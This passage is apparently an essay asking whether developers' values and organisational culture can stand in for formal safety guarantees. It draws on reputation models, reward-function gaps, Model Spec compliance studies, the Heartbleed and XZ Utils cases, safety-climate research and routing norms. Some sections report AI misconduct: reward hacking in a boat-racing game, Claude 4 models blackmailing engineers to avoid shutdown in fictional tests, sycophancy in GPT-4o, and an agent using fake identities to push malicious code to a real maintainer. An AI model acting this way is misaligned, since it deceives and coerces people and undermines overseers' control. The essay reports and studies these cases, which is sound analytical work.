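With *v* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, her future standing is worth 9. If breaking the norm would gain her 5 and someone is certain to notice, she keeps it. If someone notices only one breach in ten, her expected loss is 0.9, so she breaks it. She keeps the norm only when the chance of being noticed, *p*, is above 5/9, or about 56%.

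| Situation, with a gain of 5 | Expected loss of standing | Does the norm hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone always notices | 9 | Yes |
| Someone notices one breach in ten | 0.9 | No |
| Someone always notices, but the developer cares less about the future (*d* = 0.5) | 1 | No |
| Someone always notices, but six periods late | 4.8 | No |
| Someone notices one breach in ten, and guilt costs the developer 4.5 | 0.9, against a net gain of 0.5 | Yes |

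The row about late discovery matters for AI because a fault in a model may not show until long after release. Kreps's shared principle also affects *p* in the formula, because a breach counts as noticed only if people agree that it was one. A vague principle therefore lowers *p* even when everything happens in public.

Kreps's theory also addresses the problem of a manager who plans to leave soon and so has little reason to protect the firm's future. As Itoh explains, the reputation belongs to the firm's name, which outlasts the people who act under it. This arrangement works if each of them has a stake in passing the name on undamaged. A manager who is leaving after the next period would otherwise value her standing at only 0.9, but if she owns shares whose price depends on the firm's reputation, she has reason to value much more of the 9.

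In every row except the last, the developer is entirely selfish and keeps the norm only when doing so benefits her. We therefore can't tell from years of good conduct whether she has any values or just expects to be caught if she breaks the norm. The last row adds a conscience, which works even when nobody is watching. Reputation fails in that situation, and it is when users of a messaging service most need help. But the guilt is felt by particular people, so the company loses its effect if they leave.

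The formula also leaves out the harm to everyone else, so the most she can lose is 9 whether the breach annoys a few users or kills thousands. Reputation therefore gives weaker protection as the stakes rise, unless something such as a criminal penalty makes her loss rise with the harm. Competition can also weaken that protection by raising what she would gain from a breach.

Another weakness of a culture is that it needs many people to keep it up. In *Corporate Culture and Organizational Fragility*, Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2023) model an organisation whose members contribute voluntarily to its culture. They find that people can keep contributing because the organisation's productivity is very sensitive to what each of them does. The same sensitivity means that a small shock to the culture can stop the organisation from completing complex tasks, which surely include building an advanced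 AI safely.

### What would fill the gaps for an AI?

Developers often train an AI with a reward function, a rule that scores what it does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function is incomplete in the same way a contract is. OpenAI once rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to go in circles hitting the targets that gave points, without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for reasons economists already knew from contracts. People can't think of everything, thinking takes time and money, and some of what they care about is too hard to measure.

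Their main example is a robot that developers train in an empty room by rewarding it for carrying boxes across. When a vase of water later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A person paid by the box to do the same job would walk around the vase, even if nobody had mentioned vases to her. Law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract. She knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and that she would feel ashamed.

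Adding a rule about vases would not solve the problem. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, she should probably break the vase. But the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and stop them recovering. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They would rather build an AI that predicts what a community would judge to be wrong in each situation and treats that judgement as a penalty, which would substitute for guilt. Because the penalty depends on what people would think of the action if they considered it, the AI would have a reason to spare the vase even in an empty building.

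This makes the argument from incomplete contracts stronger than it looks in Kreps's version, since it applies to the machine as well as the firm. If every objective has gaps, a developer who tries to specify everything will fail, and something else has to fill them. But people who carry boxes rely on courts, employers, neighbours and a lifetime of correction, and a company's good intentions are a poor substitute for these. The two authors leave open whether AI would also need its own legal institutions to resolve ambiguities.

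Their proposal requires a system to know why people would object to an outcome and to give that knowledge enough weight in its decisions. Today's language models have made far more progress on the first part. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can usually say why people would object to a broken vase. As Yudkowsky had warned, the second part is a separate task.

### Do makers' views show up in their models?

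*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of models' political outlooks. Earlier researchers had mostly given models political questionnaires, but the answers can change with a question's wording, and few users talk to a chatbot that way. Buyl and colleagues instead asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". Finally, they used 61 tags to label people by views such as support for the European Union, and averaged the scores for each tag.

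The models differed by region, mostly as one would expect. American models answering in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions. Even a single model's answers varied with the language of the question.

Companies in the same country also produced different models. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people associated with equality, inclusion and sustainability, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. Teuken, a German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values, was a progressive outlier in French and Spanish.

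Of the examples here, Teuken comes closest to showing that a stated intention shaped the model. The regional differences are much weaker evidence about culture, because Chinese and American companies work under different laws, sell to different customers and train on different text. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu's model suits the local Chinese market, which is as much a commercial reason as a moral one. Comparing American companies in English removes the differences of country and language, so Google and xAI must have done something differently, though it could have been an accident of which data they used. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, and they had no separate measure of what anyone at these companies believed. Their results do support the claim that choices made during development affect a model's judgements, whether or not anyone intends them to.

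### How far do models follow written principles?

Some developers now write down the values they want their models to have. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Despite its name, the Model Spec is mostly ordinary prose, far too loose for anyone to prove that a model satisfies it. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes it as an evolving mix of background values and explicit rules that people outside the company can examine and question. Publishing it does what Kreps wanted a principle to do, because outsiders who know what the company promised are more likely to notice a breach.

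The evidence that such a document can change a model is better from experiments than from comparisons between companies, because experimenters can train a second model without the document. In *Constitutional midtraining content presence drives alignment*, researchers exposed 120-billion-parameter models to the values in Anthropic's constitution before the usual training in how to answer users. On average, these models behaved better than the comparison model on safety questions and in tests of blackmail, and the advantage remained after later training on harmless material. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, and its rate of blackmail in a fictional test fell from 65% to 19%.

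These experiments separate the effect of a document from the influence of the people who wrote it. Anyone could train a model on Anthropic's constitution, and it would presumably work just as well for a company that doesn't share the values in it and only wants a well-behaved product.

Finished models follow their makers' principles most of the time. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a minimum standard that a model should satisfy its developer's principles when the developer's own model is the judge. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. Google's score is hard to interpret because the rules came from a 2022 paper about Sparrow, an earlier chatbot. The researchers chose questions to draw out both good and bad answers, so users may not see failures this often.

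In OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec on 72% of 596 prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Some of the improvement may reflect changes to the Model Spec since OpenAI trained GPT-4o. The prompts were simple, everyday requests that didn't try to trick the model, and Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously.

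A company's announced compliance rate, such as 89%, also calls for caution because it depends partly on which model did the judging. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026), who work for the company Confidential Core AI, tested models against rulebooks that included OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents, with questions that ranged from direct requests to adversarial pressure. When they replaced the judge model, the ranking of the tested models stayed the same, but one model's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

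Rhodes and Singer also found no clear sign that models follow their own makers' principles better than other companies' principles, after adjusting for how hard each document is to follow. This casts some doubt on the idea that each company's distinctive values reach its model. It may only mean that the documents overlap, since a model trained to be honest by one company will also satisfy another company's rule about honesty.

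A company's influence is therefore easiest to see in a rule that other companies don't share. OpenAI wanted refusals to be brief, with no preaching. Ahmed and colleagues found that Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's principles better overall but did badly on this one, because they refused at length and sometimes sounded judgemental. Only OpenAI's GPT models did well on it. This is a small finding, but OpenAI does seem to have got the behaviour it wanted.

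The written principles also have gaps. Under another of OpenAI's principles, a model should try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice. Judges applied this literally and marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. They considered the instructions too specific, even though a dying person needs CPR. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) drew on a list of 3,307 values and tested models with requests in which two values conflicted. The cases where models disagreed most were linked to problems in OpenAI's document. Where the principles did not cover a case or contradicted one another, each model resolved the conflict in its own way, which its developers had not necessarily chosen.

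### A sincere value and a model that lacks it

An April 2025 update made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which went against OpenAI's published principles. Ahmed and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed how it had weighted different kinds of feedback during training. This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI wanting the model to flatter users.

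Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs in which an employer can measure only some of what matters. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will teach to the test, even if the school's governors care deeply about creativity, because the scores don't measure creativity. Sometimes the school does better to pay a fixed salary. Developers have the same problem as the governors if they value candour but reward their system for whatever users seem to like.

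Anthropic's experience with Claude 4 is better documented, though the documentation comes from Anthropic itself. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the cause was a gap in the company's safety training. Almost all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the tests the model worked by itself and used software tools such as email. Its good behaviour in conversation had not carried over. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its values may have been tied to the character of Claude.

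Showing the model examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations cut the rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. In another set of examples, the AI faced no temptation itself but gave thoughtful advice to users with ethical dilemmas. This set matched the earlier approach's best result, about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much text.

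So Anthropic's staff had the value throughout, but whether the model had it depended on details of the training examples that nobody had known were important. Their culture deserves credit for the testing that found the problem, though the tests could also mislead them. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

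Users have even less evidence. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes evidence from a model's behaviour from evidence about the process its developers followed, and finds significant gaps in the available evidence of both kinds. Someone who asked Anthropic's staff about their values, read the constitution and saw only Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score would have had three good reasons to trust the model in situations where it was still unreliable.

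## Do stronger cultures produce safer systems?

One company's experience can show whether a value shaped its product, but not how often that happens. To measure that, researchers compare many files, projects or workplaces to see whether those with better habits had fewer failures. Most of these studies cover open-source software, where the records are public, and hazardous industries, where employers count injuries and survey their staff.

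### Linus's law

The best-known claim about open-source culture is Linus's law, which the programmer Eric Raymond named after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. It holds that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people read and test a program, someone will notice each bug and someone will see how to fix it. Goertzel's case for open AI development relies partly on the same idea.

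How well Linus's law ("given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow") holds depends on how many of the reviewers can recognize a given bug. Suppose 300 people read a piece of code and each has an independent 1% chance of noticing a certain flaw. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only ten of the 300 know what that kind of flaw looks like, and the others have no chance of noticing it, the figure drops to about 10%. The word "enough" also makes the law hard to refute, because a defender can always say that too few people looked at a missed bug.

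The software engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late project makes it later, because newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. Having many developers might make code less secure for the same reasons.

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams, in *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009), tested both ideas on the Linux kernel in a version of the Red Hat operating system. In the 15 months or so before that version's release, 557 developers changed 10,454 kernel files, according to their earlier paper, *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities* (2008). They traced each vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit) reported after the release to the files that needed fixing. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as other files.

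Meneely's dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, gives the underlying percentages, using a longer list of vulnerabilities. It found that 44.4% of files with nine or more developers were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of other files. But files with that many developers were rare and made up only 9.5% of all vulnerable files.

Linus's law could still be true despite this result. The study counted people who changed a file, whereas the law is mainly about people who read and test code. Vulnerable files had also changed more often, with an average of 14.2 recorded changes against 4.0 for other files, and each change could introduce a mistake. Some files may have needed many developers because their code did difficult or dangerous work. The researchers could also count only the vulnerabilities that somebody had found, and people may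 search busy, important files more thoroughly.

One contrary result was that files were more likely to be vulnerable when otherwise separate groups of developers had worked on them. Meneely and Williams took this as support for Linus's law, since the groups had not been sharing their perspectives. Brooks could also have cited it in support of his own view, as a failure of coordination.

Meneely and Williams found the same pattern in 2010 when they extended their analysis to the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable. Wireshark had only 19 developers, so the pattern isn't limited to very large projects.

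### Does review help?

Meneely and colleagues (2014) later counted reviewers, which is closer to what Raymond meant. They analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after adjusting for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable when their reviewers had previously reviewed fixes for vulnerabilities.

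A worrying change may attract more reviewers, just as sicker patients tend to see more doctors, so the result for the number of reviewers probably doesn't mean that reviewers do harm. The result for experience is harder to explain this way, since project leaders would probably send the riskiest changes to their most experienced people. If they did, the true benefit of experience would be larger than the study suggests.

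Thompson (2017), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*, compared 2,881 projects on GitHub. They had 464,280 bug reports and other issues, too many to read, so he trained a neural network to estimate how many concerned security. Other things being equal, a project that had accepted ten more changes without review had 1.7% more security bugs. The typical number of people commenting on a change made no detectable difference, so whether a change was reviewed seemed to matter more than how many people commented on it.

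Thompson also studied projects that adopted review partway through their lives, which gives better evidence about cause. Review seemed to reduce security problems in projects already prone to them, but the total number of reported issues could go up. This could happen without the software getting worse, because people may report more problems in a project that takes problems seriously.

The same difficulty affects attempts to score a project's security habits as a whole. The OpenSSF Scorecard scores projects out of 10 for practices such as reviewing code and restricting who can change it. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) found that packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities, although models based on the individual practices explained only 9% to 12% of the variation. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*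 (Zahan and Williams, 2025) found the opposite, that packages with higher scores had fewer vulnerabilities. It used about 146,000 packages, counted vulnerabilities more completely and allowed for each project's age, size and popularity.

The later study is better, and its result favors stronger cultures. But the direction of the result changed with the method, which is troubling. The later study's findings for individual practices, including code review, also varied with the outcome the researchers measured.

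### What reviewers look for

Code reviewers rarely talk about security. *SeRe* (2026) cites a finding that only 1% of review comments in Chromium addressed it. For *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023), researchers used keywords to select 20,995 comments that might concern security from four projects in the OpenStack and Qt communities. They read them all and found that 614, or about 3%, did. Developers usually fixed the security problems that reviewers raised. When they didn't, the main reasons were that the developer disagreed with the reviewer or that somebody thought the problem wasn't worth fixing yet.

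Those reasons are cultural, and a project could change them by deciding that security objections take priority. Problems that reviewers miss are harder to deal with. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) summarises a comparison of 516 reviews that caught a security defect in Chromium OS with 374 that missed one. Reviewers caught defects more often when the review lasted longer and less often when a change was spread across many directories. A project can therefore help its reviewers by giving them time and asking for small changes. Even so, Thompson cites an experiment in which no reviewer found all the known vulnerabilities in the web software they inspected.

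### Heartbleed

In April 2014, security researchers announced a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. The flaw, named Heartbleed, let a stranger read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. The flaw had been in released versions for about two years, in code that anyone could read.

A volunteer made the mistake while adding a feature, and one of OpenSSL's few regular developers reviewed the change and missed it. There is no sign that either acted in bad faith or cared too little about security. OpenSSL had very little money and hardly any full-time staff, while companies that earned billions of dollars through websites relied on it. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015) quoted Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation, as saying of serious flaws like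 this one that "the eyeballs weren't really looking".

Zemlin's explanation saves Linus's law but makes it harder to apply. If the law holds only when people are really looking, a user has to find out whether they are. The number of people who use a program is a poor guide to this. Each company could reasonably have assumed that somebody else had checked.

Proofs are also good at ruling out flaws like Heartbleed. The rule that a program never sends back memory it was not supposed to read is simple to specify compared with a payroll or human values. A proof would have covered every message a stranger might send, including those no reviewer thought of. Nobody had paid for such a proof or for a thorough review.

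### XZ Utils

The developer who let Heartbleed through was honest. The XZ Utils case shows what can happen when a contributor isn't.

XZ Utils is a set of data compression tools included in most versions of Linux. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful contributions. Other accounts, which investigators think were probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly and urged Collin to share control. He had said publicly that his time and health were limited. Jia Tan eventually became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 released versions containing a hidden backdoor, which could have given its owner access to a great many computers.

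Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who had no role in XZ Utils, was measuring the performance of other software in March 2024 when he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He investigated, found the backdoor and published a warning. The compromised versions had reached some test releases of Linux but not most of the stable ones that organisations rely on.

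The attack exploited habits that an open-source community rightly values. Collin welcomed help, listened to complaints and gave more responsibility to someone who had done good work. Whoever was behind Jia Tan behaved well for more than two years to gain access, and did not need to fear losing the reputation this earned, because the name was disposable.

Openness still helped catch the backdoor, because Freund could inspect the software, warn everyone publicly and get a quick response from people who knew what to do. But he only happened to be measuring logins that month, and he might never have looked if the backdoor had run faster. We also can't tell from this case how often such attacks fail, because we don't know how many backdoors nobody has found.

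### A maintainer and an AI agent

Jia Tan's operator needed patience, but an AI agent has since tried something similar within days. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, described the episode in its *Incident Report* (2026). In July 2026, AISI gave agents a difficult cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

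Human review worked here, and AISI also credits a member of the public who was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that cybersecurity specialists responded by warning against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement.

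The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the safeguards that apply to public users. Some runs also had a faulty prompt, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. In a passage of its technical report quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, AISI said it was uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. The episode therefore shows that such behaviour is possible, but is little evidence of how common it will be.

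Even if each agent rarely makes a malicious submission, maintainers may face many more of them, because an agent can easily keep up several false identities. Suppose a maintainer correctly refuses 99% of malicious submissions. If she receives two in a year, she will probably refuse both. If she receives 200 and her errors are independent, the chance that she refuses them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, even though her character and skill are the same.

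### Safety climate and accidents

Open-source studies mostly measure what people do, while researchers in hazardous industries more often ask workers what they believe. The part of culture these researchers have measured most is safety climate, which is workers' shared sense of how seriously their workplace takes safety. A survey might ask whether a supervisor would stop a job because of a hazard, even if that meant missing a deadline.

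*Workplace Safety*, a 2009 meta-analysis by Michael Christian and colleagues, found a correlation of about −0.4 between a work group's shared safety climate and its accidents and injuries, the strongest link to accidents of any factor it examined. The correlation between an individual worker's own view of the climate and accidents and injuries was much weaker, at about −0.15.

A correlation of −1 would mean that accidents fell exactly in step as climate improved, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. If climate and accident rates both followed the usual bell curve, then at a correlation of −0.4, a group with a better climate than most would have about a 37% chance of a worse accident record than most, compared with about 63% for a group with a poorer climate. Accident figures are too uneven for these percentages to be exact, but they are roughly right. The difference is well worth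 having, though there are still many exceptions.

The correlation between poor safety climate and accidents doesn't show which came first. If a worker loses a finger on Monday and her colleagues fill in a survey on Friday, they will probably rate the company's commitment to safety lower than they would have before the accident. Across many workplaces, this alone would produce a correlation between poor ratings and accidents, even if climate had no effect on anyone's behaviour.

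In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, a 2010 meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues tried to separate the effect of safety climate on injuries from the effect of injuries on climate. They compared studies that related climate to later injuries with studies that related it to earlier ones. The correlation was about −0.25 for later injuries and about −0.3 for earlier ones, so injuries predicted climate slightly better than the reverse. The correlation with later injuries was also weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, as one would expect if survey answers go out of date.

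Surveying people before accidents happen helps show whether culture affects safety, but it doesn't prove it. If a foundry's old machines injured people last year, this year's survey scores may be lower, and the machines will probably injure people again next year. The survey would then predict injuries that the machines caused. Injury records can also mislead in the opposite direction, because workers may hide minor injuries where managers punish bad news. A workplace with a poor culture can then have an excellent record.

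Nuclear power is closer to the cases people worry about with advanced AI, since a serious failure could harm a whole region. A 2014 study by Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes used a survey of staff at 63 nuclear sites, nearly all of those in the United States. Sites where staff reported a stronger safety culture tended to do better on other measures of safety performance from the same period. The evidence that the survey results predicted later performance was more tentative.

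With only 63 sites, a correlation has to be at least 0.25 in size to pass the usual test for statistical significance. A real but modest effect could easily fail that test, and researchers can't enlarge the sample much by adding American plants, because there are hardly any more.

### Averages and catastrophes

Together, these studies offer some evidence that stronger cultures have fewer failures on average. The effect is modest and its size uncertain, but an employer who could cut injuries by even a tenth should do so. These findings don't set an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe.

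Researchers can count only the common failures. If a strong culture halves a plant's minor accidents from ten a year to five, while the chance of a disaster stays at one in 1,000 per year, the expected number of accidents per year falls from 10.001 to 5.001. A statistician would find a large benefit from culture, but would find almost the same benefit if the disaster had become impossible or twice as likely.

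Rare failures don't always have the same causes as common ones, so good results on common failures don't reliably show that rare ones are unlikely. On 20 April 2010, managers were visiting the Deepwater Horizon oil rig partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. That night the well blew out and eleven people died. Habits that prevent falls and crushed fingers don't necessarily help a crew interpret a pressure test on a well.

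*Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* (Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, 2015) found a similar gap in software. It compared 374,686 bugs in Chromium with 703 vulnerabilities found after release. The two were only weakly related, and relative to file size, the files with the most bugs were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities. Ordinary bug counts would therefore have been a poor guide to where the vulnerabilities were.

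A long record without a disaster gives less reassurance than it seems to. No American reactor core has melted since Three Mile Island in 1979, and by the 2014 study the country's roughly 100 reactors had accumulated about 3,500 reactor-years since then. As with a self-driving car's failure-free miles, a clean record of that length rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 3,500, or one meltdown per 1,170 reactor-years. For 100 reactors, that is about one every twelve years. The real risk may be far lower, but the evidence for that has to come from engineers' analysis of how the plants could fail, including how pumps and valves might fail together.

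To find out whether culture reduces nuclear meltdowns, a researcher would need enough meltdowns to compare plants with strong and weak cultures. If the true rate were one per 10,000 reactor-years, 100 reactors would produce about one meltdown a century. Developers of advanced AI have a much shorter record and change their systems every few months, so a good record may come from systems that are no longer in use.

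## Do shared values survive when a system is copied and run by many parties?

A researcher can study the habits of the people behind a nuclear plant or a small software project because they form a fairly definite group, but many systems have no such group. Anyone with the money and equipment can connect a network to the internet, and anyone can download an open AI model and change it. The designers of these systems may have had admirable values, but other people now run them, so whether values can stand in for formal guarantees depends heavily on how many of those people have to behave well.

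### Most of them or all of them?

Some systems stay safe as long as most participants behave. One corrupt member of a 100-person committee that decides by majority vote can't get anything passed alone. Other systems are only as safe as their least reliable participant. If 100 laboratories hold samples of a dangerous virus, a leak from any one can start an epidemic. Economists call this a weakest-link problem.

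Suppose each of 100 independent operators keeps a norm with probability 0.99. The chance that all of them keep it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

while the chance that a majority fails to keep it is less than one in 10⁷⁰. Other levels of reliability give the following results.

| Chance that each operator keeps the norm | Chance that all 100 do | Chance that more than half do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Practically none | About 97% |
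| 90% | About 1 in 38,000 | Practically certain |
| 99% | About 37% | Practically certain |
| 99.9% | About 90% | Practically certain |
| 99.99% | About 99% | Practically certain |

A majority system can therefore cope with a mediocre culture, while a weakest-link system needs a reliability that few human institutions have.

These figures assume that operators fail independently, which people with a shared culture may not do. In the extreme case, all 100 operators either keep the norm or break it together. The chance that everyone keeps it then rises from 37% to 99%, but the chance that a majority keeps it falls from nearly 100% to 99%. A uniform culture therefore helps when one bad participant can ruin the whole system, but it is a risk when safety depends on a majority keeping the norm.

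### How one network can mislead the others

Internet routing is a good case to study because norms and cryptographic checks have coexisted there for years. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each one announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, the neighbours pass the announcements on, and traffic follows them. The Border Gateway Protocol, which the networks use for this, has no built-in way to check that an announcement is true.

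A network can therefore claim somebody else's addresses as its own, which engineers call an origin hijack. In a path hijack, it inserts itself into the route between the victim and the rest of the internet. Thieves have used hijacks to steal cryptocurrency, but many hijacks are accidents. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. Pakistan Telecom's provider passed the announcement on, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

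Any single network can start a false route, but how far it spreads depends on whether other networks reject it. Suppose a false route must pass through three networks to reach a user, and each has an independent 50% chance of rejecting it. It gets through 12.5% of the time. With ten separate paths like this, the chance that it gets through on at least one is about 74%. How the largest networks filter routes matters most, because they are on so many paths.

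### Do members keep the MANRS norms?

In 2014 a group of network operators launched the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security, or MANRS. Internet providers that join agree to check their customers' route announcements before passing them on, to keep their contact details current, and to register in a public database the routes they intend to announce. A further norm, blocking traffic with forged sender addresses, is optional for them.

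*Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) was the first independent study of whether members do these things. According to the paper, MANRS did not enforce its norms. The Internet Society, the non-profit that hosted it, sent each operator a private monthly report and declined to say publicly who had fallen short. In the repeated game described earlier, this keeps the chance of being noticed low. Providers also have little incentive to follow the norms, because a hijack usually harms a provider's customer rather than the provider.

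Even so, 810 of the 849 member networks (95%) in the programme for internet providers met the registration norm in May 2022. The norm requires correct records for at least 90% of the address blocks a network announces, so the 95 networks that announced none passed automatically. Of the 39 that failed, 24 belonged to one large company.

The headline figure for filtering customers' announcements was 83%, but Du and colleagues counted networks with no customers as compliant, even though they had nothing to filter. Leaving those networks out lowers the figure.

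| Size of member network | Members | Members that passed on customers' routes | Of these, the number that passed on no bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 2 customer networks) | 451 | 104 | 101 (97%) |
| Medium (3 to 180) | 319 | 307 | 200 (65%) |
| Large (more than 180) | 24 | 24 | 0 |

Among members that had anything to filter, 301 of 435 (69%) had a perfect record, and none of the large networks did. These figures make the problem look worse than it is, because one bad route was enough to fail a network. A network that carries 1,000 routes and handles each correctly 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of a perfect record. At the median large member, only 2.5% of customers' routes were bad, and the worst large member stayed below 15%, compared with 41% for the worst large non-member. But a hijacker needs only one false route to get through, so a network with a low percentage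 of bad routes can still let a hijack through.

Members also behaved better than non-members in some respects. They had signed cryptographic records for 58.2% of their address space, compared with 30.2% for non-members. It is hard to say how much MANRS contributed to this difference, because careful networks are more likely to join, and much of the growth in the members' figure after 2020 came from companies such as Amazon and Cloudflare joining.

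The difference in filtering was smaller. Among medium-sized networks, 91.3% of members and 92.4% of non-members passed on no routes that conflicted with a signed record. Du and colleagues also cite a 2019 study that found no evidence that members were more likely to block forged sender addresses. Registering a route protects a network's own addresses, while filtering mostly protects other networks'. If members register more than outsiders but filter only about as well, self-interest probably explains more of their good conduct than the norms do. There is some evidence against this, since false routes were less likely to travel through member networks as a whole.

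Du and colleagues also contacted six large operators that were falling short. Of the five that replied, two had found and corrected the cause, and three were investigating. Representatives of two operators had not known the monthly reports existed. Others said the norms were hard to meet because of complicated business relationships and old equipment. None of this suggests bad values, and most of the errors in the six companies' records seem to have come from confusion about which part of the business, or which customer, was supposed to announce an address block.

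*Studying Conformance of MANRS Members* (Du, 2023) reports that 85% of members met both the filtering and the registration norms by November 2022. The Internet Society reported that the number of MANRS participants grew by 12.5% in 2024.

### What a signed record can check

The signed records belong to the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which dates from 2012. The holder of a block of addresses signs a record of which network may announce it. Five regional registries, the bodies that hand out addresses, vouch for the holders. To filter announcements, a network downloads the records and compares each announcement with them. It accepts announcements that match a record and rejects those that conflict with one. If no record exists, the network accepts the announcement "as if RPKI never existed", in the words of Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip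 Right Past*.

This improves on a norm because a stranger can check a signature without knowing anything about the signer's character. But someone has to sign, someone else has to reject what doesn't match, and both steps have mostly been voluntary. The share of routes with records in IPv4, the older and more common address system, didn't reach half until 2024. Du and colleagues blame cost, complexity and legal worries for the slow adoption.

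According to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026), 60.3% of IPv4 routes worldwide matched a record in February 2026, 2.0% conflicted with one and 37.7% had none. A network that refused every route without a record would have cut itself off from more than a third of all routes, so even a strict operator has to accept them because others haven't published records. Ipregistry, using another company's figures, put coverage at 67% in the middle of the year. China probably accounts for part of the increase. Kentik, a network-monitoring company, reported that Chinese coverage rose from 4% to 81% after the national registry began publishing records for the country's main providers in April. This one organization's decision raised coverage there more in a few months than persuasion had in over a decade.

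Coverage figures measure only signing. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* points out that the records are useless if networks don't reject the routes that conflict with them. In a talk on measuring this, Chung (2026) said that finding out who has signed is relatively straightforward, but finding out who filters is much harder. Earlier attempts relied on sources such as a spreadsheet that operators filled in themselves. Du and colleagues list a 2021 study that identified ten filtering networks with high confidence and a 2022 study that inferred 3,107 but didn't check the result. A user therefore still has to take a good deal on trust when judging whether her traffic is safe.

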